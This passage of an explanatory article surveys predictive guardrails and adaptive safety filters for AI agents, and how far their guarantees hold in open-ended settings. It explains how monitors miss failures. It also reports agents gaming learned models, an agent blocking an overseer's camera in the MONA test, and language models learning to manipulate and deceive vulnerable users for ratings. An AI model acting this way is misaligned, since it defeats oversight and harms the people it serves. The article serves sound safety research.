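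The share of steps on which the agent asks a question may shrink very slowly. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the share shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, the agent would ask on 3% of a million steps for n = 1 and on 53% for n = 10. Getting down to 1% with n = 10 would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that initial training data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

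### A mentor in a changing town

Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies best when an agent's own actions change its environment. It allows the environment to depend on everything the agent has done, so the environment can include drivers who learn and councils with permanent records. However, one of the agent's models has to describe those reactions correctly. The theorem also covers only events that a computer could recognise, within set limits, from the history and the latest action. If a town loses trust in its robots a year after the decisive mistake, the agent has to treat the mistake itself as the event to avoid, even though the mistake is much harder to recognise than the loss of trust.

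The guarantees by Plaut and colleagues are closer to a usable algorithm, but they assume the mentor's policy is fixed. Suppose a car asks what to do at 15 m/s with a 10 m gap beside it, and the mentor tells it to hold its speed. A year later, local drivers have learned to cut in. If the mentor would still hold speed, the agent copies a choice that has become dangerous. The 2024 guarantee still holds, but the agent is only as safe as an outdated mentor. If the mentor has adapted and would now brake, the assumption of a fixed policy is false. The speed and gap are the same as before, so the agent treats the situation as familiar and doesn't ask again.

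The 2025 result also requires fixed transition rules, and the rules are not fixed if the agent's actions change drivers' habits that it can't observe. Adding the date to the description of each situation would at least stop the agent from relying on old advice indefinitely, because the situation would eventually count as unfamiliar again. But the agent would then have to keep asking about the same situations, and the bound would no longer guarantee that its questions become rare.

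The agent also changes its human mentors. A supervisor gets out of practice as they take over less often, and one who answers hundreds of routine questions may start to approve everything. The theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they do not protect against a mentor whose judgement gets worse.

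## Predictive guardrails for general AI agents

An AI agent working on a computer can take thousands of actions a day, far more than a person could check. Developers therefore put software, usually called a guardrail, between the agent and the world. Most guardrails classify text as harmful or harmless. A newer kind predicts an action's consequences, as a robot's safety filter does, so it depends on a model of the environment that can become outdated.

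### From collisions to conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac argued in 2024 for extending safety filters to AI systems that interact with people. In one of their examples, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot says to put the kernels in a bowl, cover it with a plate and microwave it. This advice looks harmless, but the child may pick a metal bowl. A predictive filter would specify a microwave-safe one.

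Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's values, which an agent can weigh against each other, from needs such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, which it must always respect. The filter protects the needs. It does so by playing a game against an imaginary opponent who controls the person's behaviour:

V(z₀) = max_π min_h min_t ℓ(z_t)

Here z is the AI's internal state (for a chatbot, its encoding of the conversation so far), ℓ measures the distance from failure, π is the AI's policy and h is the person's behaviour. As before, states with V ≥ 0 are safe. The opponent may choose only responses that are possible under the AI's model, and Bajcsy and Fisac suggest generating these with a language model.

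Their theorem extends the guarantee for robots' filters to anything the person does within the assumed limits. The person's beliefs may change, so in principle the theorem covers a user who learns to ignore warnings. But the limits have to include everything such a user might do. A pedestrian's top speed is one such limit, but there is no comparable limit on what someone might do after a month of advice.

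The guarantee also concerns only the AI's internal state. It means that the AI never reaches a state it classifies as a failure, so the theorem still holds if a chatbot hurts a user and can't detect it. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may miss such harm. For the foreseeable future, they expect only statistical assurances, which leave room for rare disasters.

### Learning a safe set from text

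Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built and tested such a filter, with Bajcsy and Fisac on the team. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation. For each action, it estimates how close the agent would come to failure if it took that action and then did its best to stay safe. It learns this by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which reports the true margin ℓ after every step, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Training moves each estimate towards

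(1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)},

where s′ is the simulator's next state, z′ is the text history at that point, Q is the guardrail's present estimate for each next action a′, and γ is 0.99. Suppose an action leaves a car 2 m from an obstacle, and the best continuation would pass 0.5 m from it. The estimate is then about 0.5 m. If every continuation ends in a crash, the estimate is negative even though the car is still 2 m away. A negative estimate makes the guardrail step in, and its fallback is the action with the highest estimate.

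In the main test, a simulated car had to pass two obstacles. Each system in the table steered the car throughout, using text descriptions of the car's position and surroundings. The remaining runs neither succeeded nor failed.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
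| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within 8 percentage points of a filter that didn't have to rely on text. But its monitor overestimated how often the fallback policy could recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which that policy failed, and approved the rest. This is a serious weakness because the safety theorem depends on the monitor correctly predicting whether the fallback policy will succeed.

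Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard, without retraining it, to protect other language models in the driving simulation. Every model had its highest success rate with ReGuard. A guardrail that could only refuse had fewer failures, but only because a refusal ended the simulation, whereas a real car would keep moving. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because that guardrail predicted only one step ahead and detected danger too late.

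The shopping test was much smaller, with eight starting carts. The agent could remove up to five items from a cart to bring it under $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the carts (87.5%), as did GPT-4o with no special training, while an ordinary Llama model with eight billion parameters succeeded with five. Each cart accounts for 12.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of which system is better.

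In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver. One version of this driver took advice only when it seemed urgent. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capitals, which raised the success rate from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so it only had to learn how to persuade the driver.

The simulated driver was a fixed language model, so it couldn't get used to the capitals, but a real driver who saw them every day might start to ignore them. ReGuard also has no procedure for updating after deployment. Pandya and colleagues list two limitations. The method needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an outcome was safe, and the safety specification stays fixed. The simulator is a model of the world, and when it no longer matches the world, somebody has to correct it and retrain the guardrail. Training took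 66 hours for driving and 150 for shopping.

### Forecasting an agent's next steps

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) prompts a large language model to act as the world model instead of using a simulator. The paper describes an agent that upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that need the old version break.

Before each action, SafePred gives the world model the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the plan, the last few steps and a list of safety policies. The model predicts the immediate result and the likely longer-term effects in words, and lists any policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes a different action.

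Chen and colleagues tested this with an agent built on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, the share of runs that complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99%, and the share that completed the task rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, where web pages contain planted malicious instructions, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%.

Most of this improvement came from immediate risks. The OS-Harm percentages are consistent with 44 tasks with long-term risks and 56 with short-term ones. The agent already complied in 41 of the 44 long-term tasks without a guardrail, and with SafePred it complied in all 44. The paper reports a 35% success rate on the long-term tasks, but that appears to be the rate for all 100 tasks. The other figures imply 11 successes out of 44, compared with 10 without a guardrail. This is very weak evidence that SafePred can foresee delayed harm.

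SafePred's world model doesn't learn after deployment, although developers can edit the policies and the model can react to recent steps within a task. The benchmarks also used attacks fixed in advance, so no attacker could learn from what SafePred blocked.

SafePred is slow because it calls a large model at every step. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent network that keeps a running summary of everything the agent has done. It is meant to catch dangers that build up through harmless-looking steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to that folder.

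The network predicts its own next summary and derives two scores from it, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. To train the second score, Lin and colleagues label the steps before a hazard with

exp(−(k − 1)/ρ),

where k is the number of steps until the hazard and ρ sets how quickly the warning fades. With ρ = 2, the last three steps before the hazard get labels of 0.37, 0.61 and 1. At run time, DreamGuard smooths this score over recent steps, combines it with the other one, and lets the action pass, holds it or blocks it.

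DreamGuard uses conformal prediction to set its thresholds from the highest scores in past safe runs. On the benchmark that supplied those runs, it caught 96.3% of unsafe runs, usually several steps before the hazard, and gave false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark whose runs didn't resemble the calibration runs, the same thresholds caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and gave false alarms in 29.4% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating with data from the new setting.

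DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. SafePred caught only 37% of unsafe runs on the first benchmark and 15% on another. These tests measured detection in recorded runs, so they did not measure any benefit from SafePred helping an agent revise its plan. The results still suggest that SafePred's near-perfect compliance may not carry over to other tasks.

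During a run, DreamGuard updates its summary but not its weights or thresholds. Recorded runs can't change in response to a guardrail, but Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard live on an agent built on GPT-5.1, where it reached a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of the agent's usefulness. They describe no attacker who changed tactics after being blocked. DreamGuard offers no safe replacement for an action it stops, so its only fallback is to interrupt the agent.

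### When more prediction doesn't help

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents become safer as they rely more on such forecasts. The agents had no forecasts, forecasts they could request and ignore, or forecasts that could block an action. The table gives two scores out of 100, the first for safety on office-style computer tasks and the second for task completion.

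| Agent's model | No forecasts | Optional forecasts | Enforced forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Optional forecasts made two of the four agents less safe, while enforced forecasts made all four safer on these tasks. But in simulated household tasks, enforcement raised the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe only for Gemini (from 20.4% to 33.0%) and lowered it for the other three agents. Enforcement also used about six times as many tokens on the office tasks and three times as many on the household tasks.

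Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts separately, using seven prediction models on recorded runs. From a given point in a run, each model predicted whether the agent's action at a particular step would be risky, up to six steps ahead in the office tasks and three in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first. They measured accuracy over all steps and recall, which is the share of risky steps that the model flagged. The two can differ greatly. If 10 of 100 steps are risky and a model flags two of them with no false alarms, its accuracy is 92% and its recall is 20%.

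For several models, recall fell sharply after the first step while accuracy stayed fairly stable. On the office tasks, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every later step than at the first, whether or not it received the full safety rules and whether it judged the later step directly or forecast one step at a time. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly steady recall when it judged later steps directly, and some models' recall partly recovered at the later steps of the household tasks.

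Forecasting the sixth step also requires predicting the agent's actions in between, so some of the errors may come from those predictions rather than from an inaccurate model of the world. A robot's safety filter avoids this problem because, after the next action, it only has to predict the effects of its own fallback policy. Most computer tasks have no fallback as dependable as braking, which may be why SafePred and DreamGuard forecast risk instead.

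The researchers also replaced the explanations in the forecasts with irrelevant text, which raised the Qwen agent's safety score by 3.5 points and lowered its completion score by 10.5. The guardrail still used its original verdicts to block actions, so this shows that the explanations helped the agent finish its work but weren't needed to keep it safe. When the researchers reversed the verdicts as well, safety rose to 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that can do very little has few chances to break a rule.

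Another test replaced the forecast with the real result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment. The Qwen agent's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts (85.1). Knowing the next step correctly is apparently not enough if the agent handles later steps badly. In one household run with ordinary forecasts, the guardrail stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and advised switching the strip off. The strip had no switch that the agent could use, so the agent proposed pouring again. Although the danger hadn't changed, the world model now put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the guardrail let the agent pour.

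None of the prediction models learned during these tests, and nobody in the environments adapted to the guardrail. The errors therefore occurred even without changes that make a model outdated.

### A predictor without goals

A guardrail that relies on a single forecast can be confidently wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that considers many explanations of the world at once. It would answer questions about what is likely to happen without having goals of its own, and one of its uses would be to check the actions of other AI systems.

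Scientist AI would weigh each theory T by how probable it is given the data D. The probability that action *a* causes harm is then

P(harm | a, D) = Σ_T P(harm | a, T) · P(T | D).

Suppose an action has a 0.1% risk under a theory with a probability of 95%, and a 30% risk under another theory with a probability of 5%. The overall risk, weighted by these probabilities, is 1.6%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action, although its risk is below the limit under the more likely theory. Averaging the risks in this way is less pessimistic than planning for the worst plausible model, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does.

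To handle ambiguous rules, the proposed guardrail would check an action against several interpretations of a rule and block the action if it is too likely to violate any plausible one. It would also add a margin for errors in the neural network that approximates these probabilities. If the network estimates a risk of 0.6% but could be off by 0.5 percentage points, the guardrail should treat the risk as 1.1%.

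The guardrail makes no allowance for theories that its search misses. Bengio and colleagues compare this search to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. They would start with all existing scientific theories, but people may react to a new AI system in ways that no existing theory describes. The guardrail would also reject questions about situations to which it assigns a probability near zero, because its answers there could be arbitrary. As the world moved away from the training data, this rule might apply to more real situations. The guardrail would then block too much, which is safer than approving everything.

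Scientist AI would learn from a fixed dataset and keep no memory between questions, because Bengio and colleagues want to prevent hidden goals from forming. Its knowledge would therefore become outdated after deployment unless somebody retrained it or included recent facts in the question. The 2025 paper proposes a research plan and reports no tests on people who adapt their behavior. In the meantime, Bengio and colleagues plan to modify existing language models to serve as guardrails.

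Bengio and colleagues address forecasts that change what they predict. They propose asking Scientist AI what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world, and using a second copy to check whether revealing the answer could do harm. This approach suits an election forecast better than a guardrail, because a guardrail's answers decide which actions an agent takes. If a guardrail always makes a car yield, other drivers may learn to cut in front of it. A prediction that assumes the guardrail has no influence would miss this.

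*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that suitable training can produce honest and cautious predictions without creating an agent, but the argument doesn't cover what happens when somebody builds the predictor into an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a predictor could check a proposed software patch, with a separate layer comparing the predicted harm to preset limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it oversees, in which case it's unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system at all.

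### Lower cost, same danger

A planner that minimises a guardrail cost, as in LeCun's design, may favour plans whose danger its world model fails to predict. It may also change people so that they no longer trigger the cost.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed the first problem in *World Models* (2018), where they trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random, which made it harder to exploit, average survival in the real game rose to 1,092 steps.

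A more accurate model would solve that problem, but it can make the second one worse. Suppose a guardrail penalizes a delivery robot's plans according to the number of near misses it predicts for the next year. Driving slowly would lead to 40 near misses. Driving aggressively would lead to 15 in the first month and none after that, because frightened pedestrians would avoid the street. A planner that predicted this correctly would choose to drive aggressively. A hard limit of 20 near misses would have the same result, because only the aggressive plan satisfies it.

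An AI system can acquire an incentive to change its own future inputs without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested learners that were supposed to care only about their immediate reward. One action gave less immediate reward but improved the learner's situation at the next step, so these learners should never have chosen it. Some did when an outer training process repeatedly copied the most successful learners. This process favored behavior that worked over a longer period, including changing the learner's own future inputs. In a simulated recommendation system, strong learners trained this way improved their results by changing their users.

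Engineers could create the same incentive with a safety filter. If they try several versions and keep the one with the fewest recorded near misses after a year, they may select one that drove people away, even if no version planned to.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what an agent should aim for when it can change what people want. Suppose an assistant shares a user's calendar with colleagues, and its guardrail cost is 5 for each week in which the user objects. If the user objects all year, the cost is 260. If the assistant persuades the user within four weeks that sharing is normal, the cost falls to 20, but colleagues see just as much of the calendar. The designer could judge the whole year by the user's original attitude, but sharing would then still incur the cost after a user changed their mind for good reasons.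 Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of handling such changes, and all of them either allowed unwanted influence or made the agent too cautious.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, later showed that language models can learn to influence people in this way. Models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target those users while treating the rest normally. A guardrail based on average behaviour could easily miss this. Using another language model to filter out bad responses during training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

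One remedy is to stop the learner from benefiting from the changes it causes. Krueger and colleagues did this by regularly moving learners between environments, so that each one faced the effects of another learner's actions. A safety filter can't ignore its effects on people, because it has to predict their reactions to keep them safe. A designer could let the filter predict those reactions but give the planner no credit when its objective improves because people have changed. The designer would then need to estimate how people would have behaved without the agent, which is hard to do from the agent's own data.

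*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits how far ahead an agent optimises. In one test, the agent was supposed to push a single box into a hole under a camera. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in more. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how good an overseer expects it to be in the long run. The agent then gains nothing from blocking the camera unless the overseer approves of that step, and in the test it pushed in one box as intended. But an agent trained with MONA can miss good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognise.

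## Whether adaptive safety filters have a counterpart in open-ended settings

Researchers have mostly tested guardrails for general AI agents in environments that don't react to the guardrail. Robotics has a rule for choosing a safety margin when people do react. Engineers could try applying that rule to an agent that does office work.

Suppose an AI agent buys one type of part for a factory that uses 80 a week. The agent may spend €1,200 a week, and its world model forecasts a price of €10 per part. Suppliers charge whatever the price is on the day of delivery, so the safety filter sets aside the forecast price plus a margin for each part and lets the agent order only as many parts as the budget covers. With a margin of €2, the agent can order up to 100 parts a week.

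Suppliers adjust their prices to the agent's orders. With a narrower margin the budget covers more parts, and larger orders push prices up. A wider margin can push them up too, because suppliers who work out how much the agent sets aside have a reason to charge that much. The response gain κ limits this effect. If κ is 0.5, the forecast error grows by at most 50 cents for each euro by which the margin changes. Starting from a margin of €2, the rule by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues gives these results:

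| Error that covers 90% of invoices | κ | Next margin | Parts the budget covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 0.5 | €1.33 | 105 |
| €3 | 0.5 | €4 | 85 |
| €3 | 0.9 | €12 | 54 |

In the last row the factory can pay its invoices but is 26 parts short every week. For an error of €3, the rule sets the next margin at 2 + 1/(1 − κ) euros, which is above €5 whenever κ is above two thirds. Any margin above €5 leaves the factory short of parts. The safety theorem assumes that a workable plan exists at the new margin, and in this case none does.

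It is hard to know whether κ is 0.5 or 0.9. Suppliers know something about their own pricing but have good reason not to share it, and a supplier that uses learning software may not know κ either. Engineers could try several margins and measure how suppliers respond. But for a 90% target, the method needs at least 150 runs per margin, which takes almost three years at one order a week. Pooling orders for many components would be faster, but the method requires independent runs, and orders from the same few suppliers aren't independent.

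### The argument by premises

The case against a general counterpart has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An adaptive safety filter guarantees safety only if six conditions hold: failure is measurable, the unknown lies in a known class, change is slower than learning, errors show before harm, the fallback stays safe, and the response to policy changes is bounded.
2. In open-ended settings, people, institutions and other AI systems can respond in ways that nobody listed in advance, and this breaks at least one of the conditions.
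3. Any other method with a comparable guarantee would also need conditions that open-ended settings break.
4. Therefore, adaptive safety filters have no general counterpart for AI agents in open-ended settings.

The first premise is about what a filter can guarantee in advance. A filter with an outdated model and a generous margin can still keep a car on the track, as happened in the racing simulator, but no one could have guaranteed that beforehand.

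Without the third premise, the argument shows only that the methods from robotics don't transfer. The main support for that premise comes from two impossibility theorems, one by Arora, Dekel and Tewari on policy regret and one by Plaut, Zhu and Russell on avoiding catastrophe. But these theorems cover every mathematically possible environment, including ones in which the first purchase decides everything that follows. Real suppliers are less arbitrary, so although the theorems rule out a guarantee for all settings, one may still be possible for a particular market that somebody understands.

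The second premise is a claim about jobs that companies might give to AI agents, so it has to be checked against each condition. It would be true by definition if "open-ended" just meant that a condition fails.

### Six conditions in one factory

A factory can count its parts and its money, so failures that harm the agent's owner can be as measurable as those of a drone near a post, if somebody has thought to count them. Other harms often aren't measurable. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of formal safety guarantees, recommends specifying only which states a system must not enter in a given context. This spares the designer from measuring everything people value, but it can leave out harm to others. Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing AI reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, while the restaurants' systems respond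 by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although every system has met its own objective. A factory's purchasing agents could similarly order from three suppliers and cancel two of the orders, which would leave the factory with excellent records while the suppliers bore the cost.

Even if an agent can retrain overnight and its suppliers renegotiate only once a year, how fast it learns also depends on how fast data arrives. An agent that orders once a week sees one price a week, and a supplier's pricing software that updates every night can change seven times between orders. Change can also be abrupt. Trivedi and colleagues cite research on tipping points, at which a small disturbance moves a group into a different stable pattern that may be hard to leave. If the factory has two suppliers and one drops the product, the other becomes a monopolist that day, and last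 year's prices are a poor guide to what it will charge.

Testing is easier for a purchasing agent than for a car. The agent can order five parts for about €50 and see today's price before committing to a larger order. But a small order doesn't show how suppliers would respond to 80 parts a week, which is what the agent needs to know. Other errors take too long to appear. A supplier that has lost confidence in an erratic customer might decide not to replace an ageing machine. Its prices could match the forecast for another year, until the machine breaks down and the supplier can't deliver.

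Stopping is often a safe fallback for software, since an agent that does nothing can't overspend or sign a bad contract. With 160 parts in stock, the factory can stop buying for two weeks. After that it runs out of parts, so it needs a backup supplier. But a supplier that never gets an order has little reason to keep capacity free, so the longer the agent goes without using the backup, the less reliable it becomes. The factory can prevent this by always buying some of its parts there. Buying 16 of its 80 parts a week from the backup, at €14 each instead of €10, costs an extra €64 a week.

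Money can also limit the response to policy changes. Engineers don't always have to discover κ. If the factory signs a one-year contract at €12 per part, the price doesn't respond to the margin during that year. Laws and published tariffs limit other people's responses in a similar way. This is a strong objection to the second premise, since an agreement can make part of an open-ended setting behave like a closed one. But a contract restricts only what its terms cover, so a supplier who can't raise the price can still deliver late, use cheaper steel or refuse to renew.

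The most disputed of the six conditions is that the unknown belongs to a known class. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI think careful modelling can often satisfy this condition, but their critics doubt it.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a family of methods with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. A powerful AI system's outputs would have to pass the verifier before they could affect the world.

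*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be good enough for such a proof without being exact, as long as it is sound. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee if the temperature does stay below 50. For the factory, a model that puts the price between €8 and €15 would be enough, because the budget covers exactly 80 parts at €15. A model that allows any price up to €1,000 is more likely to be sound, but the budget would cover only one part at that price. A useful range has to include every price the suppliers will charge and still let the factory operate.

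Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber on the bat. The engineers approximated this contact with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. The approximation has no certified error bound, but a monitor could detect when real data depart from it and switch to a backup controller. The example shows that a rough model can be enough. However, the rubber does not change in response to what the robot learns, whereas parts of an open-ended environment may.

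According to the reply, the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The reply also excludes problems that depend on what individuals do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their combined behaviour predictable.

A purchasing agent falls in between, because averaging over many people helps only if their deviations are independent. Suppose there are 100 suppliers, and each one's price typically misses the forecast by €1. If the errors are independent, the average price misses by about 10 cents. If half of the variance comes from a shared reaction to the agent's own orders, the average misses by about 71 cents, and adding more suppliers can't bring that below 70 cents. Changes the agent causes are often shared reactions like this, so averaging reduces them much less than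 it reduces ordinary noise.

In a comment under the reply, a critic who helped discuss the original proposal, apparently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, calls the programme "vaporware" and the idea that useful sound models are feasible "risible". The critic objects that advocates cite powerful general AI to argue that guarantees are necessary, but rely on closed, well-understood domains to argue that they are feasible. Another commenter asks how anyone would construct a sound model of human psychology. The reply doesn't say how, though it describes the target as AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. It proposes containing such systems and letting out only verified answers to well-defined problems, which wouldn't help an agent whose job is to negotiate.

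Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, accepts that an unreliable neural network needs a guardrail with a world model, but argues that the model must cover what people think and how they deal with each other as well as physics, because the unforeseen consequences of AI actions affect society as much as the physical world. Worden also wants engineers to build the guardrail with conventional software or symbolic methods, because nobody can prove general properties of a large neural network. That would make the guardrail easier to inspect, but somebody would have to write down a theory of supplier behavior that stays true after suppliers learn about the agent.

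The main attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ARIA had cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the verification work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure and industry, and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* again gives the pace of AI progress as the reason. Dalrymple has since handed over to Nora Ammann and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, has turned from formal verification to a different approach to alignment.

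It may still be possible to model supply chains. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, still lists supply-chain and inventory management among the possible applications. One of the programme's teams, led by the startup HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. It is now working with companies to build and test applications. But interviews and models are still far from a guarantee that holds when suppliers react to the agent's actions.

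The best evidence for formal guarantees comes from software. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. A proof about software can cover every input an attacker might send, so it holds whatever the attackers learn, provided that the specification and the assumptions about the hardware are right. AI can make such proofs take much less work. For the factory, however, the difficult part is the assumption that suppliers will stay within the range in the model, and making the proof easier doesn't make that assumption any more likely to hold.

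The second premise is therefore true of some jobs and false of others, and a contract can temporarily change whether it is true of a particular job. The conclusion holds because it is only that adaptive safety filters have no general counterpart in open-ended settings. Engineers can still have partial counterparts, which need fewer or weaker conditions and protect against fewer harms.

### Small steps with inflated margins

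Engineers who don't know κ can change the agent's policy a little at a time. In the first row of the table, moving the margin from €2 to €1.33 is safe only if κ is at most 0.5. Moving it from €2 to €1.80 is safe for any κ up to 4, because the new margin exceeds the observed error of €1 by 80 cents, four times the 20-cent change. With small steps, engineers therefore need only a very rough bound on the response.

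This works only if the margin already covers the error. If the error is €3 and the margin is €2, the factory needs to add at least €1 to the margin immediately, whatever κ is. If it can't afford that, the agent should handle fewer orders until engineers understand what has changed.

Staged release applies the same idea to a whole product. The agent might place 5% of the factory's orders at first, then 10%, then 20%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, with more than 100 contributors) recommends studying AI's effects on mental health through a cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials. Engineers can also test each version against simulated suppliers that learn from it. Trivedi and colleagues call this dynamic evaluation and note that no existing method meets all their requirements, such as calibrating the simulated participants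 against real deployments.

Even when engineers take small steps, they need to be able to measure failure, detect errors before they cause harm, and return safely to the previous stage. They also need some bound on the response to each step. As with retraining, they have to wait until people have finished reacting before taking the next one.

The method misses harms that appear only at scale. No supplier changes its prices for an agent that places 5% of one factory's orders, but many would if the same agent bought for half the industry. The method also can't undo every harm. If a supplier closes a production line during the third stage, going back to the second stage won't reopen it.

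### Limits on the agent's own actions

The €1,200 budget is a different kind of protection, because it holds whatever the suppliers do. The payment system blocks any spending above that limit without needing a world model, a price forecast or a value of κ. Permissions work the same way, since an agent without access to the payroll can't change anyone's salary, however cleverly someone manipulates it. Casper and Mindermann include this idea, known as least privilege, among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

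Worden describes a similar simplification in the history of engineering. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it runs on rails, so its safety case doesn't have to cover streets, fields and beaches. A good permission similarly excludes whole classes of outcomes at once for an AI agent.

These limits require almost none of the six conditions. Someone still has to define the forbidden actions in terms a computer can check, and the agent must be unable to change the limit or get around it, for example by persuading an employee to pay from another account.

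The weakness of a spending cap is that it protects only money. If prices rise to €16 a part, the weekly budget covers 75 parts, five fewer than the factory needs. A stock of 160 parts makes up the difference for 32 weeks, after which production falls short. If suppliers stop delivering altogether, the stock lasts two weeks. Spending stays within the cap in both cases, but if a day without production costs €20,000, the factory loses more than the cap protects.

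A second limit can't easily fix this. The factory could require the agent to keep at least 160 parts in stock, but stock levels depend on suppliers' deliveries as well as the agent's actions. The two rules can also conflict, since 80 parts at €16 cost €1,280. Somebody has to decide, preferably in advance, which rule takes priority.

A cap can even lead suppliers to raise their prices, which it can't prevent. If they learn both the budget and the factory's needs, they can work out that the factory can pay €15 per part, and charge that. Caps on individual agents also don't limit what many agents do together. Each agent could make phantom bookings without exceeding its permissions, and Casper and Mindermann say that safety practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched.

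### Falling back when predictions fail

A monitor can compare forecasts with what happens and switch to a simpler policy when the two diverge. Ammann's plan includes this design, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. It has an important advantage over adaptation, because the monitor only has to detect that the model no longer fits and doesn't have to find a correct one. The unknown therefore doesn't have to belong to a known class.

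Suppose the margin covers nine invoices out of ten, and the agent switches to its backup supplier when at least four of the last ten invoices exceed the amount set aside. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm in ten invoices is 1.3%. If suppliers have changed their pricing so that half of all invoices exceed the amount set aside, the probability that ten invoices trigger the switch is 83%, but at one invoice a week, those ten invoices take ten weeks to arrive.

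The filter can use another safeguard alongside the alarm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a verifier that, like the monitor in a robot's filter, checks only that the backup could still recover after the next few steps. If the backup supplier needs two weeks to deliver, the agent may take risks with its regular supplier only while the factory has at least 160 parts. The filter then needs a reliable forecast for two weeks instead of a year.

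A proof's conclusion is guaranteed only if the model is right, and this kind of monitoring provides evidence about whether it is, so it makes sense to want both. The critic who calls the guarantees vaporware considers such monitoring an excellent idea, but goes too far in thinking it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

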